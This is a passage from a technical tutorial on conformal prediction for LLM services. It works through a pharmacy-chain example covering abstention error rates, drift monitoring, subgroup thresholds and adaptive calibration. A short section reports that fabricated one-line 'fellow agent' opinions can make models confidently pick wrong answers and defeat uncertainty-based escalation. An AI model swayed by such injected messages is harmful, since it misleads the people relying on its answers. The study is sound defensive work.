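The setup made these losses worse than necessary. Each calibration used only 30 questions, so the threshold for a 95% target was the largest of the 30 scores, and one false claim with a high confidence value could determine it. The confidence value was also crude. It measured how similar a claim was to a retrieved passage and how similar that passage was to the search query, but a false claim can closely resemble the passage that contradicts it. Each model also judged the support for its own claims, so the percentages depend on how accurate those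 judgments were. Filtering does lose content, but a service with better confidence values and several hundred labelled questions would probably lose much less.

A non-empty answer can also leave the customer's question unanswered. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) warns that a filter can score well by producing generic statements, even when the evidence contains the answer. It proposes reporting how often the output is non-empty, how often non-empty outputs are factual, and how often they contain enough to answer the question.

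The last of these matters most for the pharmacy, whose marking rule also forbids leaving out a relevant warning. Claim filtering guarantees only agreement with the leaflet, and it can remove relevant warnings, as it did with the ulcer warning. If the pharmacists marked the shortened answers by their full rule, raising the threshold could make a failing answer pass by removing a false claim, then make it fail again by removing a warning. Because the loss could fall and then rise as the threshold increases, the chain would have to use Learn Then Test instead of the conformal quantile. It could also exempt warnings from deletion and send any answer with a doubtful warning to a pharmacist.

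### Two error rates for a system that may abstain

When most of an answer is doubtful, the service may do better to withhold it entirely. An abstaining system has two error rates, and a supplier can quote either:

- The *joint error* is the probability that the system answers and is wrong.
- The *conditional error* is the probability that it is wrong, given that it answers.

The joint error is the conditional error multiplied by the share of questions answered. A system that answers 10% of questions and gets half of those wrong has a conditional error of 50% but a joint error of only 5%. Its supplier could truthfully promise that at most 5% of questions get a wrong answer, even though half the answers customers receive are wrong. The two rates are related in the same way as a contract's breach-free and conditional rates, with abstentions in place of failed assumptions.

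Any system can reach a low joint error by answering less, even if its confidence values are uninformative. Suppose the pharmacy's model is wrong on 28% of questions and the target joint error is 10%. If the service abstained at random on 65% of questions, its joint error would be 0.35 × 0.28, or 9.8%, but its conditional error would still be 28%. To lower the conditional error, the service has to identify the questions the model is likely to get wrong.

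The joint error is useful to the chain, which may want to limit the number of bad answers it sends per thousand questions. The customer needs the conditional error, because she already knows that the service has answered.

### Bounding the joint error

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, bound the joint error. Their system answers only if its confidence reaches a threshold. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct answer or an abstention. Raising the threshold can only turn answers into abstentions, so it never increases the loss, and conformal risk control can therefore set the threshold.

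The same method doesn't work for the conditional error, which can rise as the threshold rises. If 4 of 20 answers are wrong and a higher threshold withholds 9 right answers and 1 wrong one, the conditional error rises from 20% to 30%.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues calculated the confidence value by drawing ten extra answers and having the model judge how many agreed with its main answer. One version counted the matches. Another asked the model for the number of matches and averaged the possible numbers, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, which allows finer distinctions. They compared both versions with the probability the model had assigned to the text of its answer. They tested Google's Gemini Pro on TriviaQA and on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when someone could have visited a place.

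The table gives average results with their largest calibration sets, 3,200 questions for the puzzles and 800 for the trivia. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

| Dataset and target | Confidence value | Joint error | Abstained | Conditional error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzles, 5% | Expected matches | 3.5% | 33% | 5% |
| Puzzles, 5% | Probability of the text | 3.8% | 61% | 10% |
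| Trivia, 10% | Expected matches | 7.1% | 65% | 20% |
| Trivia, 10% | Probability of the text | 6.2% | 54% | 14% |

The system met its joint target every time, but on trivia, between one in seven and one in five of the answers it gave were wrong. Agreement between answers worked much better than text probability on the puzzles, where answers are often long and can be worded in many ways, but it had no such advantage on the short trivia answers. The simple count of matches did worst on trivia, and with it the system abstained on every question at the 10% target. Presumably Gemini was wrong too often even when all ten extra answers agreed with the main one.

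These error rates also depend on an automatic judge. For the puzzles, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues had Gemini rate how similar each answer was to the reference, and chose the cut-off using 100 pairs they had checked by hand. They calculated that the true error rate could be up to five percentage points higher than the measured one, on average. That margin is as large as the 5% target, so a measured joint error of 3.5% might mean a true error of 8.5%.

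### Bounding the error among the answers given

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* targets the conditional error. The user first chooses what share of questions the system should answer, and a conformal quantile of the uncertainty scores sets a threshold that achieves it. The method then estimates how many of the model's correct answers pass the threshold, and applies Bayes' rule:

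P(correct given answered) = P(answered given correct) × P(correct) / P(answered).

For example, suppose the pharmacy's model is right on 72% of questions, the service answers 80% of all questions, and 95% of the correct answers pass the threshold. Then the share of the service's answers that are correct is 0.95 × 0.72 / 0.80, or 85.5%.

The paper presents a lower bound of this form as a finite-sample guarantee, but the derivation wrongly treats the model's accuracy on the calibration set as its true accuracy. If the true accuracy is 69% rather than the measured 72%, the result falls to 81.9%. With several hundred calibration questions, the error is usually only a few percentage points, but a contract would have to allow for it. The user also can't set the conditional error directly. They choose how often the system answers, and the formula gives the resulting accuracy.

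The "geometry" is a way to improve the uncertainty score. It measures how much the parts of the network thought to store facts change the model's internal representation as it writes, on the theory that a correct answer draws more on stored knowledge. In the main comparison, with Google's Gemma 3 4B, this score separated right answers from wrong ones better than eight alternatives on all six datasets. Its lead was large on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and negligible on CommonsenseQA. But the new score had an advantage because 80% of each dataset went into building and training it, while the alternatives in that comparison had no such training.

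Across the six datasets, an average of 75.0% of the answers given were correct, the best result among the methods tested. The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so a stronger model might do much better. Still, the result shows that targeting the error rate among the answers given doesn't by itself make that rate low enough for medical advice.

The pharmacy can get a valid bound on its conditional error with Learn Then Test, as Kotte did. It fixes a confidence threshold in advance, runs the service on labelled questions that it didn't use to choose the threshold, and counts the errors among the questions the service answers. If the service answers 200, it passes the binomial test from the calibration section for a 10% limit with 95% confidence when at most 12 answers are wrong. The contract should state both this limit and a minimum share of questions answered, or the supplier could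 meet the limit by answering only the easiest few questions.

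## Checking whether deployment matches the calibration data

The pharmacy chain can calibrate its service correctly in January and still give its customers much less than 90% coverage in June. The coverage proof assumes that the next question's score is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. If live scores are generated differently from the calibration scores, the threshold may be wrong for them, even though the software still prints "90%".

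### What has to stay the same

A score in the calibration set depends on the question, the labelling, and the setup that turns the question into a score. The labelling matters because the chain scores whichever answer its pharmacists marked as acceptable. The setup consists of the model, the temperature, the leaflets from the retriever, the *system prompt* (standing instructions that the chain puts before every question), and any other text the model reads before it answers. *Consilience* (2026), a method for steering discussions among several language models, keeps a typical set of components fixed while it collects calibration data: the controller, routing policy, model, prompts and scoring procedure.

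A part of the system can vary in deployment if it varied in the same way during calibration. For example, if a cloud provider sends a tenth of all requests to slightly different hardware, and did the same during calibration, the questions can still be exchangeable. A change in that share can break exchangeability.

### How each part changes in use

Many companies already log their customers' questions, and a log reveals some changes but not others.

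| What changes | Example at the pharmacy | Would a log of questions reveal it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | Patients leaving hospital start to use the service and ask more about interactions | Usually, from the topics and wording |
| Selection of questions | Customers who got a poor answer ask again | Only if the log links questions from the same customer |
| Earlier turns | A customer follows up with "And with my other tablets?" | Only if the log keeps the whole conversation |
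| Labelling | A leaflet gains a warning, or a stricter pharmacist does the marking | No |
| System prompt | The chain tells the model to be brief | No |
| Model or its settings | The provider updates the model under the same name | No |
| Other text the model reads | The retriever fetches different leaflets, or another model comments first | No |

In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how coverage changes when the questions move to a new subject. They divided MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, into 17 subjects. They then calibrated on one subject at a 90% target and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs and 16 open models. Every model had pairs with coverage well below 90%, and for several models more than half the pairs had coverage below the target.

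A proven bound on the lost coverage depends on how far the distribution of scores moves, whatever the questions look like. Customers in a new town may phrase their questions differently without any loss of coverage if the questions are equally easy for the model. A log of questions can therefore suggest a problem where there is none, as well as miss a real one.

Selection can lower coverage even when the customers and software stay the same. Suppose the returned sets contain an acceptable answer for 95% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones. With four easy questions to every hard one, coverage is 90%. Then the company publishes a page answering common questions, which removes many of the easy ones, while customers who got poor answers ask again. If half of the remaining questions are hard, coverage falls to 82.5%. Staff can also cause the opposite problem by building the calibration set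 from complaints, which makes it too hard and the returned sets too large.

Follow-up questions depend on earlier turns, so they don't come from the same distribution as opening questions. The problem is worse for agents, because their own actions determine what they see next. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that calibrating each step separately gives no guarantee for the whole run. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), several models discuss a question over a few rounds, and the guarantee holds for a round chosen in advance but not if the system decides along the way when to stop. The pharmacy could treat each customer's whole conversation as one data point, or calibrate separately on second questions.

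Companies change system prompts and models more often than their customers might expect. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 cloud endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) from 10 providers. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible choices for the first word fragment of its reply. These probabilities vary between identical requests, so the researchers compared daily averages and flagged only large jumps. In a little over four months, they found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were to open-weight models, which users might have expected to be the most stable. No provider confirmed a specific change, though one replied that it makes changes regularly.

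Some changes are unintended. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or a bad update altered the system prompt of the chatbot Grok. In the same year, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected them, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. A business that had calibrated on Claude before the faults would not have detected them by checking its customers' questions for changes.

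### The same model with different settings

Coverage can fall a lot even when the model's training is unchanged. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied only the temperature (0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2) and the network's numerical precision (16, 8 or 4 bits per number), which operators often reduce to save memory. This gave 12 configurations.

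The experiments covered eight open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on four benchmarks with fixed answer options: MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions with up to ten options), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning), DBpedia-14 (sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 classes) and MobileActions (choosing a phone function for a command). The score was one minus the probability the model assigned to the answer, and the target coverage was 90%. Calibration sets had 2,500 to 8,000 questions, so random variation in the calibration sample can explain only a small part of any gap from the target. Each result averages three random splits of the data.

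In the main experiment, the deployed system always ran at 4 bits and a temperature of 0.5. Doula and Mühlhäuser calibrated it once in that configuration and once in each of the other eleven. The table averages the results over the eight models.

| Benchmark | Coverage, same configuration | Average over the other eleven | Worst of the other eleven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
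| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBpedia-14 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |
| MobileActions | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.882 |

The figure of 0.508 averages each model's own worst case. The lowest single result on MMLU-Pro was 0.443, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

The pharmacy example helps to explain the losses. Its four standard replies had probabilities of 0.70, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.04, and the first two passed the cut-off of 0.15. Halving the temperature squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives 0.92, 0.06, 0.01 and 0.003. Only the first reply then passes, so the set misses the correct reply if it is the second. Doubling the temperature gives 0.48, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.11, so three replies pass. The replies stay in the same order, but the cut-off suits only the temperature at which the chain calibrated it.

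Mismatched calibration data can also make the prediction sets misleadingly small. On MMLU-Pro, sets averaged 7.1 options with matching calibration data and 2.6 with the worst calibration data. An operator who tracked only set size might have concluded that the model had improved.

Mismatched settings don't always reduce coverage. For Qwen2.5-7B on DBpedia-14, coverage averaged 0.946 over the other eleven calibrations, above the target. But when Doula and Mühlhäuser also varied the deployment temperature, still at 4 bits, average coverage for the same model and benchmark fell to 0.567, and the worst case was 0.220. The sets in that worst case averaged 0.22 labels, so more than three-quarters of them must have been empty. Presumably the threshold came from a low temperature, where a correct label often has a probability near 1, and at a higher temperature not even the most probable label reached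 it. Always including the most probable answer would have prevented the empty sets.

Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that temperature and precision can each cause the problem when the other stays fixed, but their averages don't establish this for precision. To isolate precision, they fixed the deployment temperature at 0.5, but the average still includes calibrations at the other three temperatures. The average for MMLU-Pro, 0.648, is nearly the same as in the main experiment, as one would expect if temperature caused most of the problem.

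### The same question after other agents have answered

Other text in the prompt can shift the scores as much as changing the temperature. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated models that answered alone, then tested them on questions followed by fabricated one-line opinions attributed to six fellow agents, such as "I think this answer is (B)."

The main experiment used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2). The questions came from ARC-Challenge (a science exam) and TruthfulQA, giving 1,200 model-question pairs. Hu and Su randomly split these pairs in half 2,000 times, each time setting the threshold on one half and measuring coverage on the other. They repeated the experiment with three sets of fabricated messages.

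At a 90% target, coverage was 90.0% when the models answered alone and 73.9% when all six agents had given the same wrong answer. It rose to about 94% when the agents disagreed or were all correct. At a 95% target, unanimous wrong answers reduced coverage to 86%. At 99%, they did not measurably reduce coverage, but only because the prediction sets contained nearly every option.

Hu and Su explain the loss by counting the questions that cross the threshold. Some correct answers that were in the set when the model answered alone fall out after it reads the messages. Others were outside and come in. The change in coverage is exactly the difference between the two. For one of the three sets of messages, the counts per 1,000 questions were:

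| | Covered when alone | Fall out | Come in | Covered afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All six agents wrong | 901 | 198 | 32 | 735 |
| Agents disagree | 901 | 20 | 61 | 942 |

This accounting needs no assumption about the direction of the shift, so it works for any change of model, prompt or settings. It also shows that coverage can be a poor summary of a change. If 50 questions lost coverage and 50 others gained it, overall coverage would stay at 90%, but customers asking the first 50 would no longer get a good set.

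Coverage fell most for questions near the threshold. Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities to make a single predictor, then sorted the questions by the probability it gave the correct answer before any messages. In the lowest tenth, most correct answers were already outside the prediction sets. Coverage fell from 87% to 47% in the next tenth, just above the cut-off, from 100% to 71% in the two tenths above that, and only to 97% in the top three. Overall coverage for this predictor fell from 90% to 76%, a much smaller loss than in the tenth just above the cut-off. Hu and Su also found that a system designed to pass uncertain questions to a human can become confident enough in the wrong answer to act on it.

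With a separate threshold for each model, coverage after unanimous wrong answers was 90% for Gemma, 74% for Mistral, 72% for Llama and 61% for Qwen. A model's confidence when alone didn't predict its coverage. Gemma and Qwen both gave the correct answer an average probability of about 0.76 when alone, but the messages with wrong answers lowered Gemma's by 0.15 and Qwen's by 0.75. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, was the most confident of all when alone, and its coverage fell to 63%.

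The messages would have appeared in a log of complete prompts but not in a log of questions, because every question was the same before and after. Whether this counts as a change in the questions depends on how the contract defines the input, which is a good reason to define it as everything given to the model.

Neither study measures what would happen to the pharmacy's service. Both used small open models, far behind the best current ones, and questions with fixed answer options, so the losses may be quite different in size for a strong model that writes free text. The conditions were also severe. Few services would go from a temperature of 2 to 0.5, and six agents seldom agree on a wrong answer unless someone has arranged it or they share a source. The reason for the failure still applies, because every conformal method compares new scores with calibration scores.

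### A routine for the pharmacy

The scoring should stay the same between calibration and deployment. The pharmacy's two contracts already fix the model version, sampling settings, search software and marking rule. They should also name the system prompt and, if the chain runs the model itself, the numerical precision. The chain should collect its calibration scores from the live system rather than a test copy. If live prompts include earlier turns or comments from another model, the calibration prompts should too.

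A useful log records the complete prompt, the leaflets, the settings, the score of every candidate answer and the size of the returned set, as well as the question. Changes in these can be detected without labels. A shift in set size is worth investigating in either direction. Coverage dropped both in the worst cases on MMLU-Pro, where sets became smaller, and in Hu and Su's experiment, where the share of sets with a single answer fell from 45% to 9%.

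The chain can replay its 999 labelled questions through the live system every month and count how many scores cross the threshold in each direction. If the service chooses among standard replies, the January labels still apply, so the replay takes only computing time. If it writes free text, the pharmacists have to mark any new answers. Some scores will cross by chance when the model samples at random, so the chain should do one replay before anything changes to measure how many.

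A cheaper test can run every hour between the full replays. The method that uses the letter "x" costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices and can detect a single step of further training, but only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues reached on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return the probabilities it needs. Their later method needs only the output. It uses prompts for which two word fragments are almost equally likely to come first in the output, so a tiny change to the model can change which one appears. Neither method measures whether a change affects coverage, so the full replay is still needed to check that.

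A replay can't detect new users or outdated labels. It also assumes that the model answers test questions the way it answers real ones, which a later section examines.

Testing all three parts together requires labeling new questions. For example, the pharmacists could take 100 live questions at random each month and check whether each returned set contains an acceptable answer. The sample must be random because choosing questions that drew complaints would make coverage look worse than it is.

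If nothing has changed, the chain should find about ten misses in 100 new questions. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) explains that this number varies for two reasons. The service's long-run coverage follows the Beta(900, 100) distribution described earlier, and the number of misses in 100 questions varies around the resulting miss rate. Angelopoulos and Bates give the combined distribution, called beta-binomial, under which the probability of 16 or more misses is 4.8%. If the chain investigates whenever it finds at least 16, it will have a false alarm in about one month out of 20.

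Now suppose coverage has dropped to 80%. The expected number of misses is 20, and the binomial probability of at least 16 is 87%, so the check will probably reveal the drop in the first month. If coverage has dropped only to 85%, the probability is 43%. The same calculation for other sample sizes gives:

| Fresh labels | Investigate at | False alarms | Chance of detecting 85% coverage | 80% coverage | 74% coverage |
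| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 10 misses | 3% | 21% | 56% | 87% |
| 100 | 16 misses | 5% | 43% | 87% | 99% |
| 400 | 53 misses | 4% | 85% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A hundred labels would almost certainly have been enough to detect the loss that Hu and Su measured, but a month without an alarm is weak evidence against a loss of five points. The evidence is even weaker for small groups of customers. If one question in ten is about interactions, the sample of a hundred contains only about ten such questions.

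Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. Over twelve monthly checks of an unchanged service, the chance of at least one is about 40%. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes sequential tests that keep the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit, however often the operator checks. The tests can use labels that arrive late, and they look only for a rise in errors, so a harmless change in the questions doesn't set them off. Later papers try to reduce the number of labels needed. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) looks for a rise in errors without using any labels, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few true labels with another model's predictions. A pharmacy should be careful with substitutes for true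 labels, because a change that causes errors in the main model may also cause errors in the second one.

The chain should recalibrate before it puts a new model, system prompt, temperature or marking rule into use. After an alarm, it should look for the cause before recalibrating. If the provider changed a setting by mistake, restoring the old setting makes the old threshold valid again. If the change is permanent, the chain needs scores from the new system and labels under the current rule. It can reuse old questions if only the scoring has changed, but it needs new ones if the customers have changed. Until it has this data, it should stop promising 90% and have pharmacists check the answers.

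Recalibration restores coverage without improving the model. When Hu and Su recalibrated on answers given after the misleading messages, coverage returned to 90%, but the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. Recalibration also works only if the new conditions last long enough to collect labels. For other cases, the next section covers methods that reweight old examples, adjust the threshold as labels arrive, or use a threshold that is safe for the worst expected conditions.

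## Adjusting the guarantee for subgroups and changed conditions

When conditions change too quickly for recalibration, or some customers' questions were always harder than average, the chain has to adjust the guarantee in other ways. Each adjustment requires extra information, such as which group a question belongs to or how the mix of questions has changed.

### Why no method can promise 90% for every question

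Suppose the pharmacy's sets contain an acceptable answer for 95% of common questions but only 45% of interaction questions, which make up a tenth of the total. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45, or 90%, so the chain has kept its promise. Customers who ask about interactions would prefer a promise of 90% for each individual question. Rina Foygel Barber and three co-authors studied this stronger promise in 2021. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) summarises their result as showing that no conformal method can guarantee such coverage in general. A method could achieve it by returning nearly every possible answer, but such sets would be useless.

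The calibration data contain no information about most individual questions. Suppose one customer in a million asks a particular question, and its answer must be one of the four standard replies. The chance that this question appears among the 999 calibration questions is below 0.1%, so the calibration data will almost certainly be the same whichever reply is correct, and the method will return the same set. A guarantee for this question that assumes nothing about the distribution has to hold in all four cases. Over repeated calibrations, each reply must therefore be in the set about 90% of the time, so the set must contain about 3.6 replies on average, as it would if the model's scores were random.

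The chain can get a useful guarantee by asking for less, namely 90% coverage averaged over a group of questions.

### A separate threshold for each group

The simplest method splits the calibration set by group and calibrates each part separately. If group g has n_g labelled questions, its threshold is the score of rank

⌈(n_g + 1)(1 − α)⌉

among them. Statisticians call this *Mondrian* conformal prediction. If 99 of the pharmacy's 999 questions concern interactions, their threshold is the 90th smallest of those 99 scores, and the threshold for the other 900 is the 811th smallest of theirs. The rank argument applies within each group, so each gets at least 90% coverage. Sets for interaction questions become larger, because the model is no better at them than before.

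The chain must assign each question to a group without using the right answer, and the groups must be chosen before anyone sees the scores. Each group also needs enough labels. At a 90% target, a group with fewer than nine labels has an infinite threshold. Even with 99, long-run coverage varies by about three percentage points from one calibration set to another.

Group thresholds fail when bad answers are concentrated in a group that nobody defined. If the model answers questions about drug interactions well for adults and badly for children, coverage can be 90% across all those questions but lower for the ones about children. Adding more groups soon leaves too few labelled questions in each. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the patient is a child or the medicine is new, divide the questions into 1,024 groups, more than the number of labelled questions.

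### Groups that overlap

*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) avoids splitting the data so finely by fitting a threshold g that depends on features of the prompt and response. For the pharmacy, the threshold could be a base value plus one adjustment for interaction questions and another for questions about children. A question about an interaction in a child gets both.

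The fit minimises the *pinball loss*. If r is a question's score minus its threshold, the loss is

(1 − α) × r when r is positive, and α × |r| when r is negative.

At α = 0.1, a score above the threshold adds nine times as much loss as one the same distance below. If the chain slightly raises the adjustment for interaction questions, the total loss falls by 0.9 times the increase for each interaction question whose score is above its threshold and rises by 0.1 times the increase for each one below. At the setting with the lowest total loss, these two effects balance, so one in ten of the group's scores is above its threshold. The same holds for every other group in the list, even if the groups overlap.

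The fit must also include the new question, but its score is unknown, so the method tries possible values, refits the threshold with each, and uses the largest value that doesn't exceed its own fitted threshold. A small random adjustment then makes the success rate exactly 1 − α in each group, on average over calibration sets. The proof assumes exchangeable data and a loss that never rises when the filter deletes more claims.

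Cherian and colleagues applied this to claim filtering, in which a higher threshold deletes more of an answer. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo write biographies of 8,516 people from Wikipedia, and checked the claims with a language model that was given relevant Wikipedia passages. Their confidence values separated true claims from false ones poorly, so they counted a biography as a success if at most three false claims remained after filtering. In 200 trials, each with 5,890 calibration and 2,500 test biographies, they compared the new method with Mohri and Hashimoto's single threshold.

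With the single threshold, the failure rate depended on how many people had viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. The fitted threshold brought the rate close to the target at every level of popularity by keeping more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones. The guarantee is weakest in practice for the smallest group, people with fewer than 100 page views in a month. This group made up only 1.5% of the data, or roughly 90 calibration biographies, so a single calibration could miss its target by several percentage points.

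### A target that varies with the prompt

Strict filtering can leave very little text. Cherian and colleagues' second method lets the error rate depend on the prompt, so the system can keep most of an answer and state a lower probability that the retained text is free of errors. It replaces α in the pinball loss with α(x), a target error rate for each prompt x, and learns α(x) from separate data.

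A stated probability of 70% is useful only if about 70% of such answers are correct. The method ensures this by also grouping prompts by stated probability. For example, among answers with a stated probability between 70% and 80%, the share of correct answers matches the average stated probability. Without these groups, a system could meet the guarantee by stating 90% for half its answers and 60% for the rest while being right 75% of the time on both, because its average stated probability would also be 75%.

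The main test used medical questions from four public collections. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers, GPT-4o split them into claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo checked each claim against a reference answer. Cherian and colleagues first used 1,421 questions to find a better confidence value, a weighted combination of four existing ones. They then split the remaining questions 100 times, each time using 2,354 for calibration and 500 for testing.

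With a fixed 90% target, the better confidence value raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%. With a varying target, the system kept at least 70% of the claims in most answers, and its stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the measured rates well. In one example about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% target deleted nearly the whole answer, while a 63% target kept almost all of it.

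A 37% chance of containing an unsupported claim is too high for an answer that a pharmacy sends to customers, but knowing it would help a pharmacist decide how carefully to check a draft. Language models wrote many of the reference answers, which limits how far readers can trust these figures.

### When the mix of questions changes

*Weighted conformal prediction*, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, deals with new inputs by giving more weight to the calibration questions that resemble them. Each question x gets the weight

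w(x) = (probability of x in use) / (probability of x during calibration),

with densities in place of probabilities for continuous features. The threshold is the smallest score at which the calibration questions at or below it carry at least 1 − α of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new question, which the method treats as having an infinite score.

The weights follow from a general formula in *Kernel-based Optimally Weighted Conformal Time-Series Prediction* (2024). Suppose someone knows all 1,000 scores but not which one is new. The probability that a given score is the new one is the total probability of the orderings that put it last, divided by the total probability of all orderings. If the data are exchangeable, this is 1/1,000 for every score. If the last question comes from a different distribution, the probability of an ordering that puts question x last is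 a product of one factor from the new distribution and 999 from the old, so it is proportional to w(x).

For example, suppose 10% of calibration questions concerned interactions, and patients leaving hospital then raise the share to 50%. Interaction questions get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and common questions get 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. At the old threshold of 0.85, the sets covered 855 of the 900 common calibration questions and 45 of the 99 interaction questions. The table shows the calculation for a new interaction question.

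| | Common questions covered | Interaction questions covered | Weight covered, of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old threshold, 0.85 | 855 of 900 | 45 of 99 | 475 + 225 = 700 |
| New threshold, 0.97 | 891 of 900 | 81 of 99 | 495 + 405 = 900 |

Coverage with the old threshold would have dropped to about 70%. The new threshold restores it to 90% without any new labels. This is again an average, with 99% coverage for common questions and 82% for interaction questions.

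Separate thresholds for the two groups would have kept coverage at 90% in each, without the chain needing to know the new mix. Cherian and colleagues' fitted thresholds have the same advantage for any change that only reweights the groups in their list. Weighting is more useful when many features change at once, but the ratio is then much harder to estimate. If the chain estimated the share of interaction questions at 30%, its threshold would be too low and coverage would be somewhere between 70% and 90%.

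Large weights also make the threshold less stable. The 999 questions in the example are equivalent to only about 360 equally weighted ones, by the standard formula for effective sample size (the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights).

The method assumes that the correct answers to a given question have stayed the same. If a leaflet gains a warning, the weights can't correct old labels that the warning has made wrong. Questions about a newly launched medicine have no counterpart in the calibration set, so the ratio is infinite and no finite threshold is valid. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) notes that weighting for a supposed change loses the coverage guarantee if the mix hasn't changed.

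### When nobody knows what changed

Barber and colleagues take a different approach, with weights that the chain fixes in advance, before it sees the data. Each calibration example i gets a weight w_i between 0 and 1, and the new question gets a weight of 1. For independent data, their result is that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 × (w_1 d_1 + … + w_n d_n) / (w_1 + … + w_n + 1).

Here d_i is the *total variation distance* between the distribution that produced example i and the one that produces the new question. This is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. It is enough to measure the distance between the distributions of the scores, rather than of the examples themselves.

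Suppose 500 of the 999 examples come from last winter, each at a distance of 0.2, and 499 come from last month, each at a distance of 0.02. With equal weights, the bound allows coverage to fall by up to 22 percentage points. Reducing the weight of the winter examples to 0.1 lowers that limit to about 7 points. If conditions didn't change at all, every distance is 0 and the fixed weights don't reduce coverage on average. Lower weights also shrink the effective sample. Giving every example a weight of 0 removes the possible loss, but the service then returns every possible answer.

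To choose sensible weights, the chain needs only a rough idea of which examples are most like the new questions. For gradual change, Barber and colleagues suggest weights that shrink steadily as examples get older. But to state a minimum coverage, the chain needs upper limits on the distances, which it rarely has. The resulting bound can also be very loose. In the hospital example, the old and new mixes are 0.4 apart, so with equal weights the bound would allow coverage to fall by 80 points, when it actually fell by 20.

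*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors* (Ulmer, Zerva and Martins, 2024) uses this approach to choose sets of possible next words. For each word, the system finds the 100 stored examples whose internal representations are closest to the model's current one, weights them by closeness, and computes a threshold from their scores. The experiments covered translation into English and general text, with models of 350 million to 1.3 billion parameters and a 90% target.

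| Task | Method | Coverage | Average set, as a share of the vocabulary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation | Ulmer and colleagues | 83–91% | 16–38% |
| Translation | Ravfogel and colleagues | Over 99% | 94–99% |
| General text | Ulmer and colleagues | 94–97% | 15–59% |
| General text | Ravfogel and colleagues | 99% | 88–90% |

When Ulmer and colleagues added random noise to the models' internal representations, the prediction sets grew and coverage stayed close to the target. The generated text was about as good as text from ordinary sampling methods.

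These experimental results are good, but they don't amount to a guarantee. Ulmer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate the distances in the bound for their system. They also let the weights depend on the data, which Barber and colleagues' proof doesn't allow, and they omit the factor of 2 from the bound. In translation, coverage fell up to eight points short of the target, and they could not raise it further without making the sets very large, since even 16% of the vocabulary is thousands of word fragments.

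### Adjusting after every answer

If the pharmacy quickly learns whether each set contained an acceptable answer, it can correct the threshold as it goes. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced a method for this in 2021 called *adaptive conformal inference*. At step t the system calibrates with an error rate α_t instead of the fixed α, then updates it by the rule

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

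where err_t is 1 if the set missed and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each success raises α_t by 0.001 and each miss lowers it by 0.009. A run of misses makes the next sets larger, and a run of successes makes them smaller. The changes cancel when there are nine successes for every miss.

Over T steps, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT).

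Starting from α_1 = 0.1, this bound is 91/T, or 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 questions and 0.9 after 10,000. It holds because α_t never leaves the range from −γ to 1 + γ. If α_t falls to 0 or below, the system returns every possible answer, so it can't miss and α_t rises. If α_t reaches 1 or above, the set is empty, so the system misses and α_t falls. The total change in α_t is γ times the sum of the differences α − err_t, so that sum is also bounded, and the average difference shrinks as T grows.

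The proof makes no assumption about how the questions arise. They can change gradually or suddenly, and an opponent could even choose them. But each update requires err_t, so someone must judge each set after the service returns it. If pharmacists had to mark every answer, the service would save them little work. They could mark a random tenth, with the system updating only after those, but the bound would then need ten times as many questions to be equally tight.

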